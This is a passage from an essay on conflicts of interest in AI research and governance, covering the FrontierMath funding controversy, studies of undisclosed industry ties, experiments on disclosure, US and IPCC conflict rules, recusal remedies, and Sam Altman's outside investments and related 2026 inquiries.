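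Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing, which OpenAI would get without solutions. Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before the launch of o3.

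Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post, saying that the contract had prevented disclosure and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. However, it conceded in the clarification that the contract allowed it to tell every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor. The contract therefore explains why Epoch AI didn't name OpenAI, but not why it told many contributors nothing about the sponsor.

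Some commenters on the post cared less about the money than about the developer's access to the problems. They thought contributors had meant to build a warning system for dangerous abilities. A developer that has the problems can instead run them on dozens of experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score.

None of this shows that the 25% score was wrong. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems, and OpenAI denied using them to guide the development of o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that even the new set of 50 problems would not test o3 on problems OpenAI had never seen. He had a point, since a company with the problems could pay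 mathematicians to solve them, though there is no evidence that OpenAI did.

When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. This score is not directly comparable with OpenAI's from December, because OpenAI had tested a different model and may have used more computing time and a somewhat different selection of problems. OpenAI had an interest in a high score and access that could have helped it get one. That is a serious conflict of interest, whether or not it affected the result. An earlier declaration would have prompted people to ask for an independent test before they repeated OpenAI's figure.

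The ICMJE's rules for medical journals would have required disclosure of most of this. They require authors to state the sponsor's role and any restrictions on publication, and they advise against contracts that stop authors from publishing independently. The NeurIPS statement would have revealed the funding but not necessarily OpenAI's access to the answers.

Epoch AI's practice has since improved. On its page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Its page *Support Us* lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Scores can still be wrong for reasons that no declaration would reveal. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update to fix errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems.

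### How often people leave interests out

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla studied company money in academic AI research in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). Among the computer science professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had taken money from large technology companies. They didn't measure how many of these ties the professors had failed to declare.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured how often industry ties go undisclosed in research on social media. They searched public records for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X among the authors of 295 papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They counted funding, employment and joint work with a company's staff, within the period each journal's disclosure rules cover. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could find a tie in only 20% by checking the formal declaration,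 affiliations and acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

Some editors and reviewers also had undeclared ties. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had one with a recent tie to one of the companies, and none of the published papers mentioned it. Of the 82 reviewers the journals named, about 30% had such ties. Editors may have known privately about some of these ties, although readers did not.

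These figures could be too high or too low. The most common tie was past collaboration, and it isn't obvious that an author must declare having written a paper with a Google employee three years ago. The PNAS policy, for example, doesn't list this among financial interests. A narrower definition would produce a smaller gap. But the search could not find shares, consulting or unrestricted gifts. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the public records with editors' CVs, they found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The study probably missed more ties than it wrongly counted.

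Only 21% of the authors had such ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Those with ties tended to publish more in these journals, so a fairly small number of people could put half the literature in doubt. The study's own declaration is a good model. It goes back to a $50,000 Meta grant from 2018 and includes hotel rooms that Google and Meta paid for at conferences.

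AI research has nothing quite comparable. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. In 27.65% of them, at least one author listed a company as an affiliation, and by 2024 the share was over a third. The study measures only these open ties, so it can't show how many of the remaining authors held stock options, consulted for companies or relied on free computing from them. The field's main association, the ACL, did not require a conflict-of-interest statement, so there was often no declaration to check. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a short statement or a checkbox to the submission form, which would take little effort and is hard to argue against.

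### When disclosure makes advice worse

Even if everyone fills in the form honestly, the people who rely on their advice could still end up worse off. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by asking students to guess how much money was in jars of coins. The students earned more for accurate guesses but saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, so each received advice from another student who had taken a closer look.

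On average, advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16. Those who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know this, and about $24 if they did.

The guessers discounted the advice more when advisers declared an interest, but not by enough. Without disclosure they guessed about $17, or $3 below the advice. With disclosure they guessed about $18, or $6 below it. Disclosure led them to subtract an extra $3, but the advisers had added an extra $4, so the guessers earned less and the advisers earned more.

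Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the higher advice. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They may also feel that, after a fair warning, they are free to look after themselves. Either could affect an honest safety reviewer, although she would have a reputation to protect, while these students were strangers who would never have to answer for their advice. The guessers' difficulty applies more directly to a board. If it learns that Joan holds 20,000 options, it knows which way she may lean, but not how much to adjust her estimate of a model's risk.

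*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) describes another problem. People chose between two lotteries after an adviser had recommended the worse one. When the adviser revealed that he would gain if they took his advice, they trusted it less but were more likely to follow it. Refusing would have signalled that they thought he was corrupt, and some felt they ought to help him now that they knew what he wanted. Patients may feel similar pressure when a surgeon mentions that she owns part of the clinic, as may panel members when a respected colleague declares her shareholding and then argues for a release.

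The pressure eased when the information came from someone other than the adviser, when people could decide in private, and when they had a chance to change their minds later. A safety panel could easily arrange all three. The ethics officer could circulate the declarations before the meeting, members could vote by secret ballot, and the panel could wait a day before confirming its decision.

### When disclosure improves advice

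Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept pay that rewarded them for misleading people. When advisers had to disclose their choice, more of them turned the pay down, and their advice improved. The students with the coin jars had no such choice, because the experimenters had assigned their pay. The strongest argument for declarations in AI may be that they encourage people to avoid conflicts. An evaluator who knows that her shareholdings will be published has a reason to sell them before the work begins. Disclosure can't have this effect on an employee who can't sell her shares until her company goes public.

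The effect of disclosure also depends on professional norms. Sah (2019) found that disclosure reduced bias among advisers whose professional norms required them to put the client first, apparently because it reminded them of that duty. It didn't have this benefit where the norm was to look after oneself. The ability to punish bad advice helps too. When Church and Kuang (2009) repeated the basic set-up with investors who could pay to penalise a misleading adviser, disclosure worked in the investors' favour.

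Evidence is mixed on how disclosure affects people who are reading research rather than taking personal advice. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) had American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if the summary said a company had paid for the trial, whether the trial was rigorous or weak. Disclosure therefore made them more sceptical but no better at telling good evidence from bad.

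Peer reviewers may react even less. In a randomised trial covering 1,480 manuscripts, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) showed the authors' declarations to some reviewers at an emergency medicine journal and withheld them from others. The two groups gave almost identical ratings. Gekker and colleagues, however, justify giving their statement to reviewers by citing research that this sharpens scrutiny. RAND went further than the journal by telling its reviewers what kind of bias to look for. That may work better than handing over a form, but nobody has shown that it does.

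A declaration helps most when the person making it can still give up the interest, or when the person reading it can do more than guess how much less to trust them. A government that learns of an evaluator's shares can hire another evaluator. A chatbot user who reads in the developer's safety report that its authors hold equity can't commission a second report, and has no good way to tell how far to trust the first.

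## Who decides whether an interest matters

Once Joan has declared her options, someone has to decide whether they create a conflict and what to do about it. That could be Joan herself, a colleague or the panel's chair, an ethics officer or standing committee inside the organisation, or an authority outside it. A background paper from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2018) looked at several national science advisory bodies and found that all of them had staff or fellow scientists evaluate what participants disclosed.

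The most useful example is the US rule on research funded by the Public Health Service, a group of agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), because it moved the decision from researchers to their institutions. Under the original 1995 rule, researchers judged which of their interests were related to their research. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011) requires them to disclose more and makes their institutions responsible for that judgment.

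| | The person | Colleagues | An officer inside the body | An outside authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | US-funded researchers, 1995 rule | IPCC, for its authors | US research institutions, 2011 rule | The agency that funds the research |
| What goes in | Whatever she knows about her own interests | A disclosure form, updated yearly | Financial interests related to her job, above a threshold | The institution's reports, and any records the agency requests |
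| The test | Would the research reasonably appear to affect the interest? | Could the interest significantly impair her objectivity or create an unfair advantage? | Could the interest directly and significantly affect the research? | Did the institution follow the rule? |
| What comes out | A declaration, or nothing | Clearance, a remedy or a referral | A management plan | Conditions on grants, or a ban on funding |
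| Published reasons | None | Only for exceptions | The conflict is public, but the reasoning need not be | Records stay confidential where the law allows |
| Appeal | Nothing to appeal against | To a standing committee | Up to the institution | A hearing, if another law provides one |

When people decide for themselves which of their interests matter, nobody else sees what they leave out. The Department of Health and Human Services gives the example of a doctor on a drug company's board who believes the company wants her clinical experience and not her research. If she has to declare only interests related to research, she may leave out her income from the board in good faith, and nobody else will know enough to disagree.

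Colleagues know the field, so they can quickly tell a trivial tie from a serious one, but they may be friends with the person declaring it or need that person on the project. An ethics officer sees many cases and can compare them, but works for an institution that may want the research to go ahead. An outside authority has less at stake but usually knows only what the institution reports. Some outside rules, such as the US criminal law on federal officials' financial interests, leave little to judgement.

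### The US rule in detail

The 2011 rule lowered the threshold for declaring payments and shares from $10,000 to $5,000, counting those of a spouse and dependent children. Researchers also have to declare any stake in a company that is not publicly traded. Joan's options would therefore count even if they were worth nothing on paper.

An official at the institution then decides whether the research could affect the interest or the finances of the company concerned. If so, the official decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect how researchers design, conduct or report the study. The interest is a conflict only if the answer to both questions is yes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) allows the official to involve the researcher in answering the first question. The department added this provision after many institutions and others complained that they would struggle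 to judge without the researcher's help.

An institution that finds a conflict must write a management plan and report the conflict to the funding agency before spending any of the grant. It must also publish senior researchers' conflicts on a website or disclose them within five working days of a request. A researcher has 30 days to declare a new interest, and the institution then has 60 days to deal with it. If someone failed to declare or manage a conflict in time, the institution has another 120 days to check whether the research done in the meantime was biased.

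Some commenters on the draft rule wanted the funding agency or another outsider to make these decisions, because institutions and their officials can have conflicts too. The Department of Health and Human Services refused, saying that the rule already balanced the institution's responsibility with the agency's oversight. It also declined to say how institutions should keep conflicted officials from making these decisions, and it postponed any rule on institutions' own conflicts. This is a serious gap, because at an AI developer that copied the arrangement, the ethics officer judging whether employees' shares were a problem would receive a salary, and perhaps shares, from the same company.

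### What the change cost and what it found

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC, 2020) surveyed its members about the revised rule. Implementing it cost 72 institutions a one-off total of $22.9 million, or about $318,000 each on average. The average number of staff working on conflicts of interest rose from 1.9 to 2.7 per institution. An earlier brief, the AAMC's *Implementing the Regulations on Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2015), gives a much lower median cost of $126,000, so a few institutions must have spent a great deal.

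Researchers declared 45% more interests in the first year according to the brief, but only 20% more according to the later report, which covers a slightly different set of institutions. The number of conflicts that institutions reported to the funding agencies rose by 13%, from 880 to 997. The start-up cost works out at nearly $200,000 for each of the 117 extra conflicts, but this overstates the cost per conflict because institutions paid it once and the rule has applied ever since.

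The AAMC also reports that the average share of declared interests that institutions judged to be conflicts fell from 4.5% to 1.6%. This probably exaggerates the rise in declarations per conflict. If conflicts rose by 13% and declarations by 20% to 45%, the overall share would have fallen by only 6% to 22%. The difference might arise because the average gives small institutions the same weight as large ones.

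The AAMC concludes that the small increase in reported conflicts did not justify the burden. It has its own interest here, since its members bear the cost. *AAMC, others seek to weaken NIH proposed rule on research conflicts*, by the advocacy group Community Catalyst, had accused it of trying to weaken the rule before it took effect. The number of reported conflicts is also a poor measure of the rule's benefit, because it leaves out researchers who gave up a consulting job to avoid declaring it and does not measure whether institutions managed conflicts better.

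The AAMC's figures for 2019 are more informative about where to set the threshold. Of 701 newly reported conflicts, only 32 were worth between $5,000 and $10,000, so the lower threshold added very few. Only four rested solely on company-paid travel, although institutions considered travel among the most burdensome things to track. In almost half the cases, the institution couldn't put a value on the interest, mainly because the researcher held equity in a private company. A form for AI reviewers should therefore ask about all shares in private companies, and the exact dollar threshold for other interests matters much less.

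Institutions also carried out 89 retrospective reviews in 2019 and found no bias. But they were reviewing their own researchers, and a single biased study can look reasonable. The result would suggest that bias affected no more than about 3% of such research only if the institutions could reliably recognise it.

The rule is still in force, according to NIH's *Financial Conflict of Interest* page, but it may change. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) offers the government several options. Two of them, listed in slides from COGR, an association of research universities, are to adopt the National Science Foundation's policy across all agencies or to return to a $10,000 threshold with periodic adjustments. The rules have also become less uniform because the Department of Energy introduced its own in August 2026, according to the University of Oregon's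 *Financial Conflict of Interest Agency Regulations*.

### The climate panel's committee

The IPCC relies on volunteer experts to assess thousands of pages of climate science. Under its current policy (IPCC, 2024), the scientists who lead each working group judge authors' disclosure forms before the authors start work. A standing committee judges the leaders' own interests, takes difficult cases and hears authors' appeals. It consists of the elected members of the IPCC's Executive Committee and two people with legal expertise from UN agencies.

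The policy covers only current interests. Joan would have to declare her options, but probably not her old job, unless it could still affect her behaviour. She would also have to declare a pending application to the developer, which the journal forms don't ask about. Strong opinions don't count as conflicts unless the person stands to gain directly from the outcome. The IPCC deals with strong opinions by choosing authors with different perspectives, much as Bero and Grundy would.

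Committee members also have to step aside from some cases, including those about themselves, their business associates or their close professional connections, and appeals against decisions by a working group leadership they belong to (IPCC, 2019). Appeals by the leaders are less well protected because they go to the IPCC Bureau, which includes the committee's elected members, so some of the same people could hear a case twice. The IPCC also set up an expert group in 2011 to advise on conflicts, but an IPCC (2016) paper proposed abolishing it, and the current policy doesn't include one.

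Nearly all of this is confidential. The IPCC keeps the forms and the committee's decisions for five years after an assessment cycle ends and then destroys them. Confidentiality protects people's privacy and may make them more candid, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the committee treats similar cases alike.

The main exception lets the committee keep an author whose conflict can't be resolved, if she makes a "unique contribution" and the IPCC can manage the conflict without harm to the report. The committee then has to publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping her. The leaders can't use this exception, which is sensible because they influence many chapters and are easier to replace than the only specialist on a topic.

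### "Unavoidable" conflicts at the National Academies

The US National Academies, which convene expert committees to advise the government, also publish the exceptions they make for people with conflicts. A federal law requires them to name the people they intend to appoint and to let the public comment, before the appointments if possible, according to ORI's *Public Disclosure Requirements Applicable to the National Academy of Science* (1997). The Academies must do their best not to appoint anyone with a relevant conflict unless they promptly disclose the conflict and find it unavoidable, according to their *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest*.

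The National Academies consider a conflict unavoidable if they can't find anyone else who has the necessary expertise, is available to serve and has no conflict. They post these conflicts on their website when they form the committee. Their report *Toward Equitable Innovation in Health and Medicine* (2023) also has an appendix for them. Besides looking for alternatives, the IPCC asks whether it can manage the conflict. This question is worth adding because an irreplaceable expert can still do more harm than good.

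Publishing the exceptions helps only if the Academies find the conflicts. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021) wrote to the Academies about a committee on discarded drugs that had disclosed two "unavoidable" conflicts. POGO counted seven other members with undisclosed ties to the drug industry, including one who was working as an expert witness for Merck at $875 an hour while he served. A reader who saw the two published exceptions could easily have assumed that the other members had no such ties.

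The Academies had faced similar criticism before. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, two outside researchers objected to the ties of at least six members of a 20-person panel on genetically engineered crops. The Academies first defended their "tested and trusted" policies, but announced a review a month later. Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* reports that their president announced changes in May 2017. The discarded-drugs committee came later, so the changes evidently did not satisfy POGO. It wants the Academies to disclose as much as possible and to justify every exception publicly.

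### Remedies, from weakest to strongest

The weakest remedy is to publish the conflict and do nothing else. This takes little effort and lets the expert stay on the panel, but she still owns her shares. Readers may not discount her views enough, as happened with the students and the jars of coins.

If Joan recuses herself only from the vote, she can still try to persuade the other members. Her recusal can also change what counts as a majority. If a release needs three votes from a panel of five, three of the remaining four have to agree, so Joan's recusal has the same effect as a vote against. If a release needs a majority of those voting, the other four might tie. A panel should settle which rule applies before anyone has to step aside, because by then the choice of rule may decide the outcome.

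Recusal from the discussion is a stronger measure. The New York Academy of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest Policy* for trustees keeps the interested party out of the room, and a trustee who would benefit from a transaction can't vote on it or count towards the quorum.

Even so, Joan could influence a decision without being there. She may have told her colleagues what she thinks of the model, or helped choose which test results they would see. If she chairs the panel, junior members may be reluctant to oppose what they know she wants. Someone who will soon need her support on another matter has a reason to agree with her. None of this has to be improper, or even deliberate. In their rules for oversight committees, the National Academies warn that the risk grows with a member's seniority in her own organisation and with how much the Academies depend on that organisation for support. An evaluator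 that depends on a developer for access to its models should worry likewise about panel members from that developer.

Recusal works better if it starts early. Joan should step aside before the panel sets its agenda, stop receiving the papers, and have someone else supervise any staff who work on the case.

Institutions can also change how the work is done when someone involved has a conflict. The Department of Health and Human Services suggests appointing an independent monitor or modifying the research plan, and some institutions in the AAMC survey leave the data and statistics to staff who are not researchers. These measures suit a long study better than a vote, because checking the work takes time.

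Selling all the shares ends the financial interest, but it may be impossible for now, as it was for Joan. A partial sale or a pay cut is easier to arrange. One institution in the AAMC survey made researchers who were paid more than $25,000 by a company reduce that pay to $25,000, but it is hard to see why $25,000 would be harmless.

An owner can put her investments in a blind trust instead of selling them. A trustee then buys and sells without telling her what the trust holds. This works only after the trustee has sold the original shares, because until then she knows what is in the trust. If the shares are in a private AI company that doesn't allow sales, the trust makes almost no difference.

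The strongest remedy is to exclude the person from the panel. This prevents most of the informal influence, but the panel loses everything else she knows. Excluding everyone with ties to a developer could also leave a panel that understands the models less well or leans against the developer.

### The case for letting people decide for themselves

Joan could judge her own interests in a few minutes, while an institution following the US rule may take 60 days, and her panel votes in two weeks. She wouldn't have to show her finances to colleagues. She also knows things that are hard to put on a form, such as whether her old team had anything to do with the new model. Some experts may refuse to serve if the process is too intrusive. One institution told the AAMC that its researchers felt as if they had "done something wrong".

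The main objection to self-determination is that people are poor judges of their own bias, like the agents who underestimated how far their role had shifted their valuations. An honest reviewer who clears herself could make the same mistake. Self-determination may also keep the wrong people on a panel, because reviewers who worry about their own bias are more likely to step aside than those who are sure they have none.

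An independent adjudicator can decide similar cases consistently, but only among the cases it sees. The department accepted that institutions would reach different decisions under its rule, so two researchers with identical shareholdings can still get different answers at different universities. Only an authority that covers all the institutions could prevent this, but it would take longer to decide and know less about each case.

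Most of the advantages of letting people judge their own interests remain when someone else decides. The adjudicator can ask the person about the context, as the US rule allows, and keep most of what she says confidential, as the IPCC does. To save time, it can review members' interests when they join the panel and later check only what has changed. It is harder to answer the argument that experts are scarce.

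Suppose a panel has to decide whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and only six people can interpret the test results properly. Two work for the developer, two own shares in it, one is a paid consultant to a rival, and the last has no conflict but is too ill to serve. If one of the shareholders judged her own conflict of interest, she would have to decide whether the panel could manage without her. She would have reason to say no, both because it is flattering to feel needed and because she could profit from taking part.

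An ethics officer applying the National Academies' test might reach the same answer, because everyone available has a conflict. But the officer would have looked for alternatives first, and the public would learn about the conflict. The officer could still be wrong, because judging who is irreplaceable takes some of the candidates' own expertise, and few other people have it.

A panel can be right to involve the shareholder even if her judgement is biased. Suppose the panel would spot a dangerous flaw 40% of the time without her and 80% of the time with her. If her shares led her to explain away a quarter of the flaws she would otherwise have reported, and her colleagues always believed her, the panel would still catch 60%. She would have to explain away half of them before the panel did no better than it would without her. Nobody knows the real figures, but the less expertise the other members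 have, the more bias the panel can tolerate from her.

This is a good reason to hear from her but a much weaker reason to give her a vote. She can explain the results, answer questions in writing and leave. But if the others can't follow her explanation, they may simply vote the way she seems to want, and her recusal will change little. To reduce this problem, the panel can ask her to state, before she sees the results, which ones would make her consider the model dangerous. It can also put the same questions separately to the rival's consultant and examine any disagreement. If the panel expects to need her again, it should ask her to sell her shares as soon as the company allows.

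## Executives and directors with outside investments

The ethics officer could send Joan out of the room because Joan had no power over the officer's job. A chief executive usually has that power, so company law leaves decisions about his conflicts to the board of directors. Suppose the head of an AI developer owns a tenth of a small chip maker and wants the developer to buy its chips. The purchase may be a good one, and the law doesn't forbid it. The test is whether people with no stake in the chip maker approved the purchase knowing that he had one.

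### Approving an interested executive's deal

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so section 144 of that state's corporation law covers deals in which their directors have a personal interest. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that, until 2025, section 144 kept a deal from being void merely because an interested director had attended or voted at the meeting that approved it, but did not address whether the director had breached his duties.

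The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) gives executives much more protection. A court can't award damages against an executive over his interest in a deal if the company follows one of two procedures. The usual procedure is a vote of the board or one of its committees. All the members must know the material facts about his interest, including whether he started or negotiated the deal, and a majority of the disinterested directors must approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has an interest in the deal, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend it. The company can instead put the deal to a vote of its disinterested shareholders. Even if the company does neither, the executive is still protected if the deal was fair to the company and its shareholders.

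A director is disinterested if she is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. Her interest is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity. At a listed company, courts presume that a director who meets the stock exchange's independence rules is disinterested. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise.

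The chief executive in the example could therefore suggest buying the chips and negotiate the price himself. If he sat on the board, he could also count towards the quorum at the meeting that approved the purchase. The New York Academy of Medicine doesn't allow trustees with a conflict of interest to do this.

Shareholders who suspect that the directors didn't know all the facts may struggle to find out. The 2025 act limits most inspections to formal records, such as minutes, board papers and questionnaires about directors' independence. The executive's emails to the chip maker would usually stay private. Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the new section 144 in February 2026, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026). The court also let the changes apply to older deals that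 nobody had challenged in court before the legislature took up the bill.

### What a company must publish before it sells shares

A private company can keep nearly all of this confidential. Before selling shares to the American public, however, it must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, the S-1 must list about three years of the company's related-party transactions. These are dealings worth more than $120,000 in which a director, executive, large shareholder or one of their close relatives has a material interest.

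The company must also describe its policy for approving such transactions. The policy could be as useful as the list, because readers can use it to check whether the company followed its own rules. But a company may first file a confidential draft, and it need not publish the filing until 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

### OpenAI's rules and the 2023 complaint

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added a for-profit partnership in 2019. It announced then that only a minority of its directors could hold stakes in the partnership. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, such as decisions about payouts. This voting rule was stricter than section 144 in one respect, because it applied even when the company was not making a deal with anyone on the board.

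However, the rule had a large gap because it covered stakes in OpenAI's partnership but not in companies that might sell to OpenAI. In November 2023, two of the board's six members, co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, held OpenAI shares. The other four could presumably have voted on a payout, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, who held no direct equity in OpenAI but had invested heavily in other companies.

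Altman had run Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and had personally invested in hundreds of companies. He put $375 million into Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, and $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that this was basically all his liquid wealth.

The board dismissed Altman that November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Some of the directors felt they knew too little about his start-up holdings to tell how he might gain from deals he pursued for OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. Former directors also cite concerns about his honesty and his resistance to oversight in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman returned within days, after nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees had threatened to leave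 (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

A new board said it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an audit committee to review the conflicts of directors and officers. It never published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Altman had to declare every holding, who decided which ones mattered, or whether he could propose a deal and later recuse himself from it.

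### What came out in 2026

Much of what the public knows about Altman's investments comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a rival. On 12 May 2026 Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's holdings, valued at the end of 2025, in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), the largest were $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro. The list also included the chip maker Cerebras, four smaller technology and drug companies, and Reddit, whose shares Altman had sold by then.

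The table shows four deals in which Altman's role is fairly clear. The account of the Stoke Space talks and the Helion investment comes from unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal, and most of the rest comes from Altman's testimony.

| Deal | Altman's interest | What he did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion electricity, 2024 | Large shareholder and chair | Suggested working with Helion in 2022 and vouched for it, then recused himself | Agreement signed |
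| Reddit content, 2024 | Shares worth over $600 million when Reddit went public that year | Took part in the talks and left final approval to the board | Agreement signed |
| Stoke Space rockets, 2025 | Shares held through his family office | Proposed that OpenAI buy or control the company | Takeover talks lapsed |
| Helion investment, 2026 | Stake worth $1.7 billion | Proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million | OpenAI refused |

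The proposed Helion investment would have been by far the most valuable to Altman. OpenAI would have paid $500 million for only about 1.4% of the company, valuing it at about $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025. That price would have helped set the value of everyone else's shares. If Altman's stake had risen in proportion, it would have gone from $1.7 billion to about $11 billion on paper, or slightly less after dilution from the new shares.

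OpenAI's refusal shows that the company could turn down its chief executive. It still agreed to a deal giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, although Helion had not yet shown that its technology could produce more electricity than it used. Helion then cited the contract when talking to investors. Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI, was to lead a smaller funding round that valued Helion at $15 billion, nearly three times its previous valuation.

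The Cerebras contract was worth $10 billion, but Altman's stake in the company was worth only $3.2 million, less than a thousandth of his estimated wealth. The stake needed to be declared, but it is weak evidence that he had much to gain. Cerebras also lists Brockman, Sutskever and the OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo as investors. Russell, in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*, reports that a coalition of critics called these holdings evidence of self-dealing and asked California's attorney general to investigate. If D'Angelo's holding was material, the directors approving the contract should not have counted his vote.

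### How much the recusals achieved

Altman's defence is fairly strong under Delaware law. He testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their 2024 agreement, and that he didn't sign it. On Reddit, he said other people were in the room with him and the board would approve any final terms. He left Helion's board in March 2026, as the two companies explored a larger deal. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" about his other companies, according to Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal report. If the disinterested directors knew about Altman's interests and his part in the deals, their approval could protect him under section 144, even though he suggested some of those deals.

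Altman's account of the Reddit deal describes something weaker than ordinary recusal. Someone who negotiates a contract has influenced the price, the terms and perhaps the choice of partner before the board sees it. With Helion, he withdrew from the decision after raising and recommending the idea. A board that hears about one energy company from its chief executive may never ask what other suppliers would offer.

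Altman's recusal also leaves the decision to people who depend on him. Some OpenAI employees stayed out of a Slack channel about the Helion investment because they worried that their comments might end up in court. Their caution is understandable, but it meant that the directors might never hear some of their doubts. Brockman, OpenAI's president, is not an obvious replacement when Altman steps aside, because the trial revealed that Brockman holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman has backed and a share of Altman's family fund.

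Some conflicts never come before a board for approval. Altman asked the Japanese investor SoftBank to put money into Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank might have agreed partly to please him, and he might have felt indebted to it. OpenAI was not a party to the Helion investment, so its board had no contract to approve.

Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, so he gains less from a higher share price, which is an advantage when he has to decide whether to delay a product. But it also makes his outside holdings more important, because his OpenAI salary was only $66,000 in 2024. Boards of listed companies normally prefer to give executives shares in the company and bar them from large stakes elsewhere.

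OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, a start-up working on brain-computer interfaces. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected to the deal before it was complete. Altman helped found Merge Labs and sits on its board, but a spokesperson said that he owns no equity in it. He has duties to both companies, so on Rodwin's definition he has a conflict even without any shares.

The defence's main weakness is that outsiders can't check it. Taylor may be right that Altman told the board everything, but the earlier directors said they couldn't get a clear picture. Without seeing the policy, the declarations or the audit committee's decisions, nobody outside the company can tell whether the system improved after 2023.

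### The inquiries and the lawsuit

In a letter to Altman on 8 May, James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), said the committee was investigating whether nonprofits' money had inflated the value of companies in which their executives held stakes. He asked Altman to provide, by 22 May, a briefing on the audit committee and all documents since 2015 on that committee and on OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies. The requests were sensible because the documents would show what the policy required and whether it had changed.

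Four days later, ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely before it sold shares to the public. In their letter, they accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) links the states' interest to their pension funds, which often invest in whole groups of companies and so would probably have to buy OpenAI's shares once it was listed.

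Both letters rely on the Wall Street Journal's reporting and add little evidence to it, and neither establishes that Altman broke a rule. Their requests for documents are more useful than their accusations. Comer and all ten attorneys general are Republicans, and Comer had supported Musk's work in government, although Altman was also an ally of President Trump.

In his lawsuit, Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm. On 18 May an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding, as Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. The jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict therefore neither vindicates Altman's recusals nor proves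 Musk's allegations. Musk said he would appeal.

*OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) reports that by June OpenAI had filed a confidential draft for a share sale. In September Altman confirmed that the company would not go public in 2026, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026). The delay postpones the public filing in which OpenAI would have to describe its conflict policy.

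### Anthropic and xAI

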